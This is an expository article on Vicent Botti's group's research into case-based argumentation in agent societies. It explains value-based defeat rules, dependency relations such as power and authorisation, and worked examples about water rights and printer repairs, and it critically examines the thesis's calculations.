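# Vicent Botti's research on argumentation and case-based reasoning in agent societies

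## Why agents in a society need to argue, and what the Valencia group built on

Vicent Botti is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, in Spain, who works on multi-agent systems. An agent is a program that acts on its own for a person or an organisation and exchanges messages with other agents. From about 2009, Botti, Stella Heras, Vicente Julián and several colleagues worked out how agents can settle disagreements by arguing. An agent proposes a solution to a shared problem, other agents object and give their reasons, and the group tries to agree on one solution. The agents draw their arguments largely from records of past problems and disputes, and they take account of who is arguing with whom.

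The fullest statement of this joint work is *Case-Based Argumentation in Agent Societies* (2011), a doctoral thesis by Heras Barberá, who also publishes as Stella Heras. Julián and Botti supervised it. In the acknowledgements she writes that she owes a good part of the work to a colleague named Jaume, presumably Jaume Jordán, who later co-wrote *Argue to agree* (2013) with her and other colleagues. Martí Navarro led a later paper, *Towards Real-Time Argumentation* (2015), with Heras and colleagues. Botti now directs the university's institute for artificial intelligence, UPV-VRAIN (2026), and is director general of ValgrAI, a Valencian body for AI training and research.

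### The problem

In an open multi-agent system, agents come from different builders and may enter or leave at any time. Nobody can ensure in advance that they have the same goals, so they come into conflict when they have to share a resource or agree on a repair.

Heras Barberá starts from the fact that people do not judge an argument by its content alone. A subordinate takes on a task from a superior more readily than from an equal. As a PhD student, a person accepts arguments from a supervisor that they would never accept as a researcher. A worker negotiates her own salary differently from how she bargains as a trade union delegate, because a delegate may have to argue for what the members want even if she would prefer something else.

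The subordinate and the student defer because of a dependency relation, the group's term for what one role owes another. The delegate's case involves values, which are goods such as economy or solidarity that an argument promotes and that each agent ranks in its own order. Dependency relations and values can interact, since a superior may impose a ranking on subordinates. Roles, groups, value rankings and dependency relations make up the agents' social context. An agent society is a set of agents with such ties under common norms.

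Heras, Botti and Julián (2014) give the example of a call centre in *An Ontological-based Knowledge-Representation Formalism for Case-Based Argumentation*. Operators there heed an expert more than one another. A technician may want the best repair as a member of an expert group but the quickest one as a project manager, because late answers can bring financial penalties.

When the group began, researchers mostly used "agent society" to mean any organised team of agents with roles and common goals. In *Strategic Argumentation in Open Multi-Agent Societies*, a two-page thesis outline, Heras (2010) found "little work, if any" on how social relations affect the way agents argue. To fill this gap, the group combined a method of reasoning from past experience with Phan Minh Dung's theory of conflict between arguments and Trevor Bench-Capon's extension of that theory to values.

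### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar past problem and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks before. If the important symptoms are similar, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the new patient. A program works in the same way. It describes the new problem by its features, retrieves the most similar stored case, proposes that case's solution, adjusts it where the two problems differ and checks the result. It then learns by storing the new problem with its outcome, including failures and their causes.

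Heras and colleagues use a printer fault to show what such a record looks like. An operator called Stella holds a case for a non-network printer (brand br1, model myPrint, year 2012) with a paper jam and no error message. The solution is to open lid 1, remove the jammed paper and reset. Her colleague Vicente holds a case for the same model with the same fault, but his record also lists recycled paper, and its solution is to stop using recycled paper in that printer. Both have reasoned properly from experience, but they disagree, and case-based reasoning gives them no way to choose between the two solutions.

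### Which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the field its standard way to decide which arguments a reasonable person can hold in a dispute. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and attacks(A, B) means that A is an objection to B. The definitions ignore the content of the arguments entirely and use only the pattern of attacks:

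- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

Less formally, a preferred extension is a position that does not contradict itself, has an answer to every objection, and cannot include any further arguments without losing one of those two properties.

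In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the other government because it does not recognise his (i₁). The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either (a). The first answers that her government is a terrorist one, which would justify the refusal (i₂). Here i₁ and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂. The set {i₁, i₂} is admissible, because its only attacker is a and both members attack a in return. The set {a} is not admissible, because a does not attack i₂. So {i₁, i₂} is the only preferred extension, and the first speaker wins because i₂ goes unanswered.

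Other disputes have no such tie-breaker. In a well-known puzzle, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and another that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions with one argument in each, and agents who must settle on one solution are deadlocked. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, although it may be empty, as it is when the framework's only argument attacks itself. The pair (AR, attacks) also does not record who put an argument forward or what that agent cares about.

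### Attacks that fail

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* deals with what the agent cares about. Suppose one person wants to raise income tax because doing so promotes equality, and another opposes the increase because enterprise deserves its reward. Their arguments conflict, but neither person is likely to withdraw. Each can accept that the other has a point and still rank equality and enterprise differently.

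Bench-Capon therefore adds to Dung's pair a set of values V, a function val that gives the value each argument promotes, and a preference relation valpref that ranks the values for a given audience. He then distinguishes attack from defeat. Argument A defeats argument B if and only if attacks(A, B) holds and valpref(val(B), val(A)) does not. So an attack fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, but succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

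Under Dung's definitions, the tax dispute ends in the same deadlock as the Nixon puzzle. For an audience that puts equality first, the argument from enterprise no longer defeats its rival, which leaves one preferred extension, in favor of raising the tax. An audience that puts enterprise first gets the opposite result.

Bench-Capon showed that some arguments survive under every ranking of values, so audiences who will never agree on their values may still have to accept some of the same arguments. For example, three arguments might form a ring in which X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. X and Y promote economy, and Z promotes solidarity. On Dung's definitions nobody can accept any of the three, but once an audience ranks the two values, Z survives under either ranking. If the audience prefers solidarity, Y's attack on Z fails and Z stands. If it prefers economy, Z's attack on X fails,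 so X stands and defeats Y, which was Z's only attacker.

This scheme does not account for obedience, so an order from a manager carries no more weight than a remark from a colleague. The Valencia group kept Bench-Capon's distinction between attack and defeat and added dependency relations to it.

### The systems that came before

Before designing anything, Heras, Botti and Julián reviewed the systems that already used past cases to help agents argue, and found only five (*Challenges for a CBR Framework for Argumentation in open MAS*, 2009).

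PERSUADER, which Katia Sycara built in the 1980s, mediated labour disputes between a company and its trade union. A mediator agent looked up past negotiations with similar parties to guess what each side wanted, then proposed a contract covering matters such as salaries, pensions and holidays. If only one side accepted, the mediator tried to persuade the other, for example by citing similar parties that had accepted the same terms, or an occasion when the reluctant party had behaved differently. If a party tried to leave the negotiation early, the mediator could threaten it.

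ProCLAIM, by Pancho Tolchinsky and colleagues, also used a mediator, this time between agents arguing over whether an organ was fit for transplant. The mediator checked their arguments against medical guidelines and compared the whole pattern of argument with patterns from earlier transplants. It could accept an argument that the guidelines ruled out if past cases supported it. HERMES, by Nikos Karacapilidis and colleagues, served human users. It drew their discussion as a tree and searched past discussions for useful next moves, but the users chose the arguments and entered the preferences that decided the winner.

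In the two remaining systems, the agents dealt with one another directly. In Leen-Kiat Soh and Costas Tsatsoulis's system, each agent controlled a few sensors and needed its neighbours' help to track moving targets. An agent searched its past negotiations for the kind of information most likely to persuade a particular neighbour, and the neighbour agreed once the evidence passed a threshold.

AMAL, the work of Ontañón and Plaza, in *Learning and Joint Deliberation through Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems*, comes closest to what the Valencia group later built. Each agent has a private store of cases, proposes a classification for a new problem and justifies it by the features that mattered. Other agents reply with a more specific argument or with a counterexample from their own stores. To rank the competing arguments, the agents count the cases that fit each justification. With Y cases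 that support the conclusion and N that contradict it, the confidence is

C = Y / (1 + Y + N),

with Y and N summed over all the agents. Ontañón and Plaza use a toy problem about crossing a road, with four stored cases. "Wait, because the light is red" has two supporting cases and no counterexample, and so scores 2/3. "Cross, because no cars are passing" has one of each and scores 1/3. Heras and colleagues describe the winner as the answer that most agents predicted, which is not quite right: the formula counts cases, so one agent with a large store can outweigh several with small ones.

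The review's criticisms of the five systems follow from the demands of open systems. PERSUADER ranked its arguments by a fixed hierarchy, and Soh and Tsatsoulis's agents adapted old cases with rules specific to their sensor network. ProCLAIM had been applied first to transplants and then to wastewater treatment, but its agents could still make only the arguments that a fixed repository allowed, and someone had to supply and maintain that knowledge. AMAL handled only classification, and every agent needed some prior knowledge of the problem. PERSUADER, HERMES and ProCLAIM relied on a mediator or the system itself to manage the debate, but an open system may have no such manager. All five assumed that participants were honest. These criticisms concern design, and Heras and colleagues saw little prospect of formally comparing how well the systems worked because they did such different jobs.

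Two years afterwards, Heras Barberá added the criticism that matters most for the later work, that none of the five could handle agents' values and dependency relations. This is broadly fair, although ProCLAIM's mediator could accept an argument rejected under both the guidelines and the past cases because the agent making it had a high reputation or a particular role. However, role and reputation represented expertise there, not who must obey whom.

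### Cases or rules

Most argumentation systems of the time produced arguments by applying inference rules. Heras Barberá gives two reasons against doing so in an open system. Rules require an explicit model of the domain, which is hard to write in advance when agents and circumstances keep changing. Rules are also awkward to update, because someone has to check whether each new one contradicts or duplicates an old one. A record of what agents argued and how it turned out needs no explicit domain model. Aamodt and Plaza similarly argue that, in learning, keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalising from it.

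The argument is plausible but rests on general principle, and Heras Barberá words it cautiously, saying that tracking arguments "could be relatively simple" and that case-based systems are easier to maintain "in most cases". Using cases also takes work, because somebody must decide which features describe a problem before a program can judge two problems similar. The 2014 paper assumes that each application has a suitable vocabulary for this. An agent that joins with an empty store has no past cases to argue from, a problem similar to the weakness the group had found in AMAL. The group's agents can fall back on argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning from premises to a conclusion and are effectively rules.

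Cases also go out of date. Heras and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that arguments drawn from old cases can become obsolete when participants come and go or change their views. They proposed adapting or deleting such cases, but warned that adaptation rules written for one domain can quickly become obsolete too. An agent also can't safely store everything it hears, since some participants may be mistaken or malicious. The review called checks on trust and reputation "essential" for an open system, while the thesis repeats the passage almost word for word but calls them "important".

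Reasoning from cases still requires people to model the domain, but it replaces some of the rule-writing with describing and checking records and removing those that are no longer useful. This works well where an organisation already keeps such records, as a call centre does with its old support tickets, but its value is doubtful when agents meet a kind of problem that none of them has seen.

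## How roles and values decide which argument wins

Before roles and values can settle an argument, a program needs to know who holds which role and who prefers what. Heras Barberá therefore defines an agent society as a tuple, which is an ordered list of components:

Sₜ = ⟨Ag, Rl, D, G, N, V, Roles, Dependency, Group, val, Valpref⟩

The subscript t marks a moment in time, because agents come and go. The first six components are sets: the agents (Ag), the roles (Rl), the kinds of dependency relation (D), the groups (G), the norms (N) and the values (V). The other five connect these sets. Roles, Group and val give each agent its roles, groups and values. Dependency orders the roles, and Valpref orders the values separately for each agent and each group. In both orders, the higher item is on the right. "Farmer < BasinAdministrator", under the relation of power, means that the administrator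 has power over farmers, and "solidarity < economy" means that an agent prefers economy to solidarity.

The thesis calls both orders "reflexive, symmetric and transitive". "Symmetric" must be a mistake, since it would give any two related roles the same rank. A year earlier, *On a Computational Argumentation Framework for Agent Societies* (Heras, Botti and Julián, 2010) described them as pre-orders, which allow two roles to share a rank but don't require it.

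### What one role owes another

The group took its three dependency relations from earlier work by Dignum and Weigand, and illustrates them with the users of a river basin:

- **Power:** an agent must accept another's request because the other dominates it. Farmers have to comply with what the basin administrator announces.
- **Authorisation:** an agent has committed itself to provide a service, so a request for that service creates an obligation once the agreed conditions hold. A farmer who has contracted to do a job for a neighbour breaks the agreement by refusing.
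- **Charity:** an agent is willing to answer a request but has no duty to. This is the default between two farmers.

The basin comes from mWater, a prototype market for water rights that Botti and other colleagues designed around an aquifer in La Mancha Oriental, in Spain. Buyers, sellers and other water users have a charity relation with one another. Third parties, meaning users whom a transfer might affect, have authorisation over them, and the administrator has power over them. A jury that settles disputes has power over the administrator, and the market facilitator, who runs the trading, has power over both.

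### When an attack succeeds

An argumentation framework for an agent society is a triple ⟨A, R, Sₜ⟩, which adds the society Sₜ to Dung's set of arguments A and attacks R. Heras Barberá also defines a version for each agent that uses the agent's own value ranking. This version records the agent's role in putting forward each argument, so the same agent can speak as a farmer in one argument and as a delegate in another.

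Her rule for defeat extends Bench-Capon's. Argument a₁, from agent ag₁, defeats argument a₂, from agent ag₂, if and only if three conditions hold:

1. a₁ attacks a₂.
2. ag₁ does not rank the value of a₂ above the value of a₁.
3. ag₂'s role has neither power nor authorisation over ag₁'s role.

The first two conditions are Bench-Capon's, with ag₁ as the audience. The group added the third, under which a subordinate's attack on a superior's argument fails even when the subordinate's argument promotes the weightier value. A charity relation between the agents does not block attacks. Two arguments that promote the same value can defeat each other if neither agent outranks the other.

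The definitions of conflict-free sets, acceptability and preferred extensions largely follow Dung's theory, with defeats in place of attacks. Because the rankings differ between agents, the preferred extensions can differ too, so agents may disagree about which arguments have won.

### Two farmers and one water right

Heras Barberá tests the definitions on a dispute in which a farmer offers a water right for transfer and two others, F1 and F2, both want it. F1 argues that his land adjoins the seller's, which makes the transfer cheap and so promotes economy. F2 argues that there is a drought and his land is almost dry, so giving him the water would save a crop and promote solidarity. If they cannot agree, a jury will step in, and avoiding a jury counts as a third value. The basin administrator supports F1, arguing that this will keep the jury out.

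The thesis breaks the dispute into six arguments:

| Argument | Put forward by | Claim | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | F1 | F1 should get the water | Economy |
| A2 | F2 | F1 should not get the water | Solidarity |
| A3 | F2 | F2 should get the water | Solidarity |
| A4 | F1 | F2 should not get the water | Economy |
| A5 | F1 and the administrator | F2 should let F1 have the water | Avoiding a jury |
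| A6 | F2 | F1 should let F2 have the water | Avoiding a jury |

A1, A4 and A5 favour F1, while A2, A3 and A6 favour F2. Each argument attacks all three on the other side and none on its own side, which makes eighteen attacks. Under Dung's definitions alone, each side forms a preferred extension, so the dispute ends in the same deadlock as the Nixon puzzle.

F1 ranks economy first, avoiding a jury second and solidarity last. In his view, all six attacks by A2 and A3 fail because they promote solidarity, which he ranks last. A6's attacks on A1 and A4 fail because economy outranks avoiding a jury. A6's attack on A5 also fails, but for a different reason. Both arguments promote the same value, so his ranking does not block the attack, but the administrator supports A5 and has power over F2. All nine attacks in the other direction succeed. F1's only preferred extension is therefore {A1, A4, A5},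 and in his view he gets the water. Without the administrator's power, A6 would defeat A5, but A1 and A4 would still defeat A6, so the result would be the same.

F2 ranks the values in the opposite order: solidarity, then avoiding a jury, then economy. If the administrator has only a charity relation to the farmers, every attack by A2, A3 and A6 succeeds. The only opposing attack that succeeds is A5's on A6, because those two arguments promote the same value, but A2 and A3 both defeat A5. F2's only preferred extension is therefore {A2, A3, A6}, which gives him the water.

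### Recomputing F2's view under the administrator's power

The thesis reports that when the administrator's power is restored, F2's preferred extension becomes {A1, A4, A5}, so F2 has to conclude that his rival should get the water. Heras Barberá takes this as proof that the administrator's power prevails over the farmers' values. However, the result does not follow from the attacks she lists as successful, or from her rule applied with F2's values.

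Her list drops A6's attack on A5, as the power relation requires, but keeps the attacks of A2 and A3 on A5. Those also come from F2, so the power relation should block them too. If they stay, F2 would face a tie between two preferred extensions, {A1, A4, A5} and {A2, A3, A6}, because A5 is the only argument that defeats any of A2, A3 and A6, and A2 and A3 attack it in return.

Removing the two attacks does not fix the result, because the list also wrongly includes A5 defeating A2 and A3, although F2 ranks solidarity above avoiding a jury. Applying the rule with F2's values throughout removes those attacks too, so nothing defeats A2, A3 or A5. A2 and A3 defeat A1 and A4, and A5 defeats A6. The only preferred extension is {A2, A3, A5}, which contains arguments both for giving F2 the water and for F2 letting F1 have it. The set counts as conflict-free only because the attacks from A2 and A3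 on A5 fail on rank and A5's attacks on them fail on values.

This contradiction can arise whenever a subordinate ranks his own value above his superior's. Neither attack succeeds, so both arguments stand. Under Bench-Capon's rule, when two arguments attack each other, at least one attack must succeed because an audience can't rank each value above the other. The third condition removes that guarantee.

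The rule can also be read another way. As worded, it makes an attack's success depend on the ranking of the agent who makes it, whereas the definition of acceptability and the worked example for F1 use the ranking of the agent whose view is in question. If each attacker's own ranking decides, F2's attacks on A5 still fail because of power, but A5 now defeats all three of F2's arguments, and the reported result follows. In the charity case, however, all eighteen attacks then succeed and the deadlock returns, whereas the thesis reports a win for F2. The two farmers would also always reach the same view, which would defeat the purpose of giving each agent its own framework.

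| How the attacks are judged | F2's view under power | F2's view under charity |
|---|---|---|
| By F2's ranking throughout | {A2, A3, A5} | {A2, A3, A6} |
| By each attacker's own ranking | {A1, A4, A5} | {A1, A4, A5} or {A2, A3, A6} |
| By F2's ranking, but a superior's attack always succeeds | {A1, A4, A5} | {A2, A3, A6} |
| *Reported in the thesis* | {A1, A4, A5} | {A2, A3, A6} |

Both reported results follow if power blocks F2's attacks on A5 and also lets A5 defeat A2 and A3 whatever F2's values are. A5 then protects A1 and A4, which would otherwise lose to F2's arguments. Heras Barberá's rule includes only the first effect, but she hints at the second when she says, in describing the society, that a superior could impose its values on a subordinate. If F2 has to adopt the administrator's ranking, which puts avoiding a jury first, A5 defeats A2, A3 and A6, and the result is again {A1,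 A4, A5}. The thesis contradicts itself on whether the administrator ranks economy or solidarity second, but the outcome is the same either way. Her conclusion about power is therefore defensible, but it needs a stronger rule than the one she states.

The 2010 workshop paper does not contain another version of this calculation. It uses a smaller dispute with three arguments, and its definition of defeat mentions neither values nor power, although the example relies on the administrator's power to make F1 give way. The same three researchers, publishing as Heras Barberá, Botti Navarro and Julian Inglada (2012), returned to the framework in *Argument-based agreements in agent societies*. Its abstract describes a translation into a neural network that computes the acceptable arguments. The abstract mentions no correction to the water-rights result, but it might not mention one even if the article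 made it.

### Should rank settle an argument?

One objection to the rule is that it lets a higher-ranking agent win against a better argument. If the administrator were mistaken and no jury would intervene whoever got the water, F2 could point this out, but a farmer's attack on the administrator's argument fails whatever its content.

Dignum and Weigand's relations concern what an agent must do when another agent makes a request. The defeat rule applies them to arguments, so an agent that must comply with another's requests cannot win an argument against that agent. This is a problem because a clerk who has to carry out a manager's order may still know that the manager's reason for it is false, and can explain why while complying.

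Authorisation causes a similar difficulty. It obliges an agent only to provide a particular service under agreed conditions, but the defeat rule blocks the agent's every attack on the other party's arguments, even arguments unrelated to that service. In mWater, third parties have authorisation over buyers and sellers, who could therefore never defeat a third party's complaint about a transfer, even a baseless one. Only another third party, or someone of higher rank such as the administrator, could defeat it.

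Heras Barberá anticipates part of this objection. She writes that dependency relations could be stronger than values "in some cases", depending on the application, and that a norm could invalidate a dependency relation. A designer might, for instance, suspend the administrator's power whenever a farmer disputes a fact. But the defeat rule contains no such exception and no reference to norms, so the designer has to think of the exceptions and change the society's dependency relations to match. The 2012 neural network may be less absolute, since its designers could tune how much importance it gives attacks.

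The importance of the objection depends on the model's purpose. The rule is reasonable for describing organisations in which subordinates do give way, since a system that ignored rank would predict their disputes badly. But for finding the best solution to a problem, it is sound only if higher-ranking agents tend to know more. The group's later call-centre tests with experts and managers bear on whether they do.

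### From separate views to one decision

The other objection is that the definitions produce a view for each agent rather than a verdict for the society. When the administrator has only a charity relation to the farmers, F1 accepts {A1, A4, A5} and F2 accepts {A2, A3, A6}. The two sets share no arguments, and the definitions give no way to combine them.

In the thesis, the administrator controls the process and makes the final decision. This can work for a river basin, which has an authority with that job, but it means that someone outside the calculation decides. In a group of equals, nobody would have that role. The dispute also assumes the need for an outside decision-maker, since the farmers expect a jury to intervene if they can't agree.

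One possible answer is to combine the agents' value rankings into a single ranking and use it to work out the winning arguments. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) illustrates this with three experts who debate a ban on diesel cars. It combines their rankings using the Borda rule, under which each expert gives a value one point for every value ranked below it. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. The panel then judges all attacks by the resulting order.

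The same method produces a tie when applied to the two farmers, because their rankings are exact opposites and each of the three values gets two points. If the administrator also votes, ranking avoiding a jury first, economy second and solidarity last, the scores become 4 for avoiding a jury, 3 for economy and 2 for solidarity, which matches the administrator's own ranking. The values alone still do not settle the dispute, because A5 and A6 both promote the top value and defeat each other, so each side again forms a preferred extension. F1 gets the water only because the administrator's power protects A5 from A6.

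Agents may also prefer to keep their rankings private and reveal only which attacks they think succeed. A group could combine those judgements directly, for example by keeping every attack that at least half of the agents accept. Lisowski and colleagues prove that no method with certain natural properties can guarantee that some ranking of values will fit the combined attacks, so the group might be unable to justify its decision by what it cares about. The group could instead infer a ranking from each agent's attacks, but several rankings can fit the same attacks. They show that, under standard requirements, the collective result can depend on which of these rankings is picked.

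Other researchers try to do without a common ranking. *Agreeing what to do* (Black and Atkinson, 2010) describes a dialogue between two cooperative agents who share a goal, such as colleagues choosing a restaurant. Each agent judges the arguments by its own values and agrees only to an action it finds acceptable, so the two may accept the same restaurant for different reasons. This would suit a call centre, where one operator might favour a repair because it is quick and another because it is cheap. It is less promising for farmers who compete for the same water.

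Neither approach deals with roles. The experts in Lisowski and colleagues' method have equal votes and no obligations to each other, so anyone applying the method to an agent society would have to decide whether the administrator's ranking should count for more than a farmer's.

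## How agents build arguments from past cases

The defeat rule compares existing arguments, and the dispute over the water right began with six of them, but an agent in a running system has to produce its own. *Case-Based Argumentation Framework. Reasoning Process* (Heras Barberá, Botti Navarro and Julian Inglada, 2011) presented the records that agents draw on and the process that turns them into arguments. Heras Barberá gave a full account in her thesis a few months later.

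### Three stores of knowledge

Each agent can draw on three stores:

- **Domain-cases** are past problems with the solutions that someone applied, such as Stella's and Vicente's printer repairs. Their fields vary with the application.
- **Argument-cases** are past arguments, with details of who argued with whom and how the argument fared. Their fields are the same in every application.
- **Argumentation schemes** are general patterns of reasoning, each with critical questions that can challenge its conclusion.

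Domain-cases help an agent find a solution. Argument-cases help it judge whether that solution, or a particular defence of it, is likely to persuade the others. An argument-case has these fields:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Problem | The premises of the argument; the identity, role, norms and value ranking of the agent who made it, the agent who received it and their group; the dependency relation between the two agents |
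| Solution | The conclusion; the value it promoted; whether it came from cases, schemes or both; whether it ended the dialogue as acceptable, unacceptable or undecided; the attacks it received |
| Justification | The cases and schemes behind the argument; a graph of the dialogue in which it appeared |

The record includes attacks on the argument even if they failed, because an argument that has withstood criticism may be more persuasive next time. The dialogue graph could help an agent abandon a negotiation that resembles an earlier failure or predict an opponent's next move, but the group's worked examples don't use it.

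The group's ontology, ArgCBROnto, is a formal vocabulary that lets agents from different developers understand one another's cases and arguments. Agents can also use it to make simple inferences, such as that a printer error is a kind of hardware error. A search for printer errors can therefore find cases filed under hardware errors.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Heras and colleagues illustrate the attacks with the jammed printer. The customer's report has the same six features as Stella's case, including the absence of an error message. Vicente's case lists recycled paper but has no entry for error messages.

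A **distinguishing premise** is a feature that makes a past case a poor guide to the present problem. It can be a feature of the problem that one agent's case shares and the other's lacks, or a feature that the problem description omits and for which the two cases have different values. Stella can therefore object that Vicente's case has no entry for error messages. Objecting that it specifies recycled paper seems better, since the customer never mentioned recycled paper, but the definition rules this out because Stella's own case has no entry for paper.

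A **counter-example** is a stored case that fits the current problem and includes every feature of the opponent's case, but has a different solution. Vicente can counter Stella's case with a second case that has all six of its features plus recycled paper. The definition favours the more detailed record, even though the extra detail may not be true of this customer's printer.

Vicente also has an argument-case from an earlier dialogue, in which Stella defeated his first case by pointing to the missing error message. He therefore defends his solution with the second case, and she finds no answer. He also uses that case to attack her solution, but this fails from her point of view because she ranks speed above quality and he is only her equal. Neither solution is defeated, and the expert in charge has to choose.

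A **critical question** challenges a conclusion that an agent drew from a scheme. The expert's group ranks savings first, quality second and speed last, so the expert would normally choose Vicente's solution, which promotes quality. But if the deadline in the customer's contract is close, a scheme for exceptional cases lets the expert put speed first and choose Stella's solution. The manager knows that deadlines do not count as exceptions for this project and raises a critical question on that point. This restores the original ranking, so Vicente's solution wins.

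The manager's objection succeeds because managers have power over experts. Vicente, an operator, could not have defeated the expert with the same fact because experts have authorisation over operators.

The type of critical question also determines who must supply evidence. If the question challenges an assumption of the scheme, the agent who used the scheme must support that assumption. If the question raises an exception, as the manager's does, the challenger must provide evidence for it.

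### From a problem to a position

An agent with a new problem goes through four steps to choose the position it will propose:

1. **Retrieve similar cases.** By the formal definition, a domain-case matches the problem if they have at least one feature in common and agree on every feature they share. The case may have other features as well. In the algorithm, the designer of the application supplies a measure of similarity and a threshold.
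2. **Form positions.** Each solution found in the matching cases can become a position. So can the conclusion of a scheme whose premises fit the problem.
3. **Sort by value.** Positions that promote the agent's most preferred value go into level 1, those that promote its next value into level 2, and so on.
4. **Rank within each level.** The agent scores each position by a weighted sum of its similarity to the problem and its support factor, which measures how similar arguments did in the past. It proposes the highest-scoring position in level 1.

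An agent can also combine cases and schemes in step 2. It adds to the problem description any new feature that the retrieved cases share, then looks for schemes that fit the longer description. The agent can find solutions this way that it would miss using the original description, but the method involves guesswork. If the similar printer jams on record all involved recycled paper, the agent will assume that this one does too.

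An agent sorts positions first by the value they promote, so past experience affects its choice only among positions that promote the same value. A doubtful repair that promotes the agent's favourite value ranks above an excellent one that promotes its second-favourite value.

### The support factor

To work out the support factor, the agent retrieves argument-cases whose problem and social context resemble the present ones. Suppose it finds n of them, of which c argued for the solution it is considering. Of those c arguments, a ended the dialogue as acceptable, and t of those a had come under attack. Three parts of the support factor are simple ratios:

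- **Persuasiveness degree:** PD = a / c, the proportion of arguments for this solution that other agents accepted.
- **Support degree:** SD = a / n, the proportion of all the retrieved cases that are accepted arguments for this solution.
- **Risk degree:** RD = t / a, the proportion of accepted arguments for this solution that came under attack.

Each ratio counts as 0 if its denominator is 0. The other three parts are averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

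- **Attack degree (AD)** is higher when accepted arguments for the solution drew more attacks.
- **Efficiency degree (ED)** is higher when fewer steps remained before the dialogue ended.
- **Explanatory power (EP)** is higher when more cases and schemes stood behind the arguments.

The support factor is then

SF = w₁·PD + w₂·SD + w₃·(1 − RD) + w₄·(1 − AD) + w₅·ED + w₆·EP,

where the weights add up to 1. Risk and attack degree enter as 1 − RD and 1 − AD because lower values are better.

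The following example is invented. An agent retrieves ten similar argument-cases, two for solution X and eight for solution Y:

| | Solution X | Solution Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for it | 2 | 8 |
| Accepted | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted despite an attack | 2 | 3 |
| Persuasiveness | 2/2 = 1.0 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Support | 2/10 = 0.2 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Risk | 2/2 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

X has never failed, but it has a short record and has always met resistance. If the agent uses only these three parts and weights them equally, X scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.62, so Y wins. If persuasiveness gets more than about 64 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, X wins. The agent's tactic is the set of weights it chooses.

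Persuasiveness ignores the amount of evidence, so two successes out of two score higher than six out of eight. Support corrects for this, but it also penalises a good solution that few agents have proposed. Heras Barberá deliberately doesn't let accepted arguments for rival solutions lower a solution's persuasiveness, because a problem may have several good answers and agents with different knowledge may reach different ones.

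The risk formula oddly assigns a risk of 0 to a solution that appears in none of the ten cases, because it has no accepted arguments to count. With the three equal weights, the resulting maximum safety score gives that solution a total of 0.33, not far behind X. A solution that agents had argued for many times and always rejected would score the same. The thesis is also inconsistent about the formula, since its pseudocode divides t by c instead of a, which would reduce Y's risk to 0.375.

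Agents use the same scores to choose between possible attacks. If two attacks tie, the agent prefers the one with the more persuasive kind of evidence. Accepted argument-cases rank highest, followed by domain-cases, critical questions, schemes, distinguishing premises and finally the premises of the problem. Heras Barberá reasons that a record of a real dispute carries more information than a general pattern.

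### The water dispute in a drought

A dialogue protocol governs which messages agents can send and how they can reply. Each agent has a commitment store, which lists its current position and the arguments it has put forward. All participants can see one another's positions, but only the two agents in an exchange can see the arguments made in it. An agent can hold only one position at a time, must retract an argument before asserting one that contradicts it, and may not repeat an argument to the same opponent.

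Heras Barberá demonstrates the protocol with another version of the dispute between F1 and F2. The basin administrator **opens** the dialogue by sending everyone in the basin the details of the offered water right, including its owner, volume, price and district. The administrator and both farmers **enter**, and the farmers search their domain-cases. F1 finds a similar transfer that he won because his land lay within 100 metres of the seller's, which promoted economy. F2 finds one that he won during a drought because his land was dry, which promoted solidarity. Each farmer **proposes** himself as the beneficiary.

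The administrator then asks both farmers **why**. A farmer who receives this message must justify his position or withdraw it, so each **asserts** a supporting argument that includes his past case.

The administrator also knows there is a drought. In the basin, avoiding a jury normally ranks first, economy second and solidarity last. A scheme for exceptional cases, adapted from the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, lets the administrator replace this order in a drought with one that puts solidarity first, avoiding a jury second and economy last.

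The administrator searches its own cases and finds three possible attacks. It has one counter-example to F1's case and one to F2's. It can also cite the drought as a distinguishing premise against F1, because his past transfer does not fit a problem that includes a drought. Attacking F1 helps F2 and so promotes solidarity, while attacking F2 promotes economy. Under the drought order, the administrator prefers to attack F1.

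To choose between the two attacks on F1, the administrator consults its argument-cases and finds that an argument like the one from the drought failed in the past. However, the group in that record ranked solidarity last despite a drought. The administrator infers that the argument took place in another basin, where droughts did not change the value order, and discounts the failure. This inference is weak because the record lists the same administrator and the same farmer, but the difference in values is a good reason not to rely on the record. Without that difference, the administrator would have ruled out the drought argument even as a fallback.

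The administrator finds that an argument similar to the counter-example succeeded in a matching social context and promoted the same value, so it uses the counter-example to attack F1's argument. F1 cannot defeat the attack because the administrator has power over farmers. F1 finds no further support for his claim and withdraws his position. The administrator closes the dialogue by telling all the participants to accept F2's position, and F2 gets the water.

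In the version with six arguments, the administrator supported F1 and F1 won. The drought reverses the result by changing which farmer the administrator attacks. F2's case was no safer than F1's, since the administrator had a counter-example to each. Economy normally outranks solidarity, so without the drought the administrator would presumably have attacked F2, who would have had no better defence against its power than F1 did. The farmers use past cases to enter the discussion, but the administrator's values and rank determine who wins.

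Agents can also use the protocol without a central authority, and can hold several two-party exchanges at once. If more than one position survives, the group can settle on one by vote or at random, although a random choice gives the losing side no reason to think the decision was right. The group can also set a time limit.

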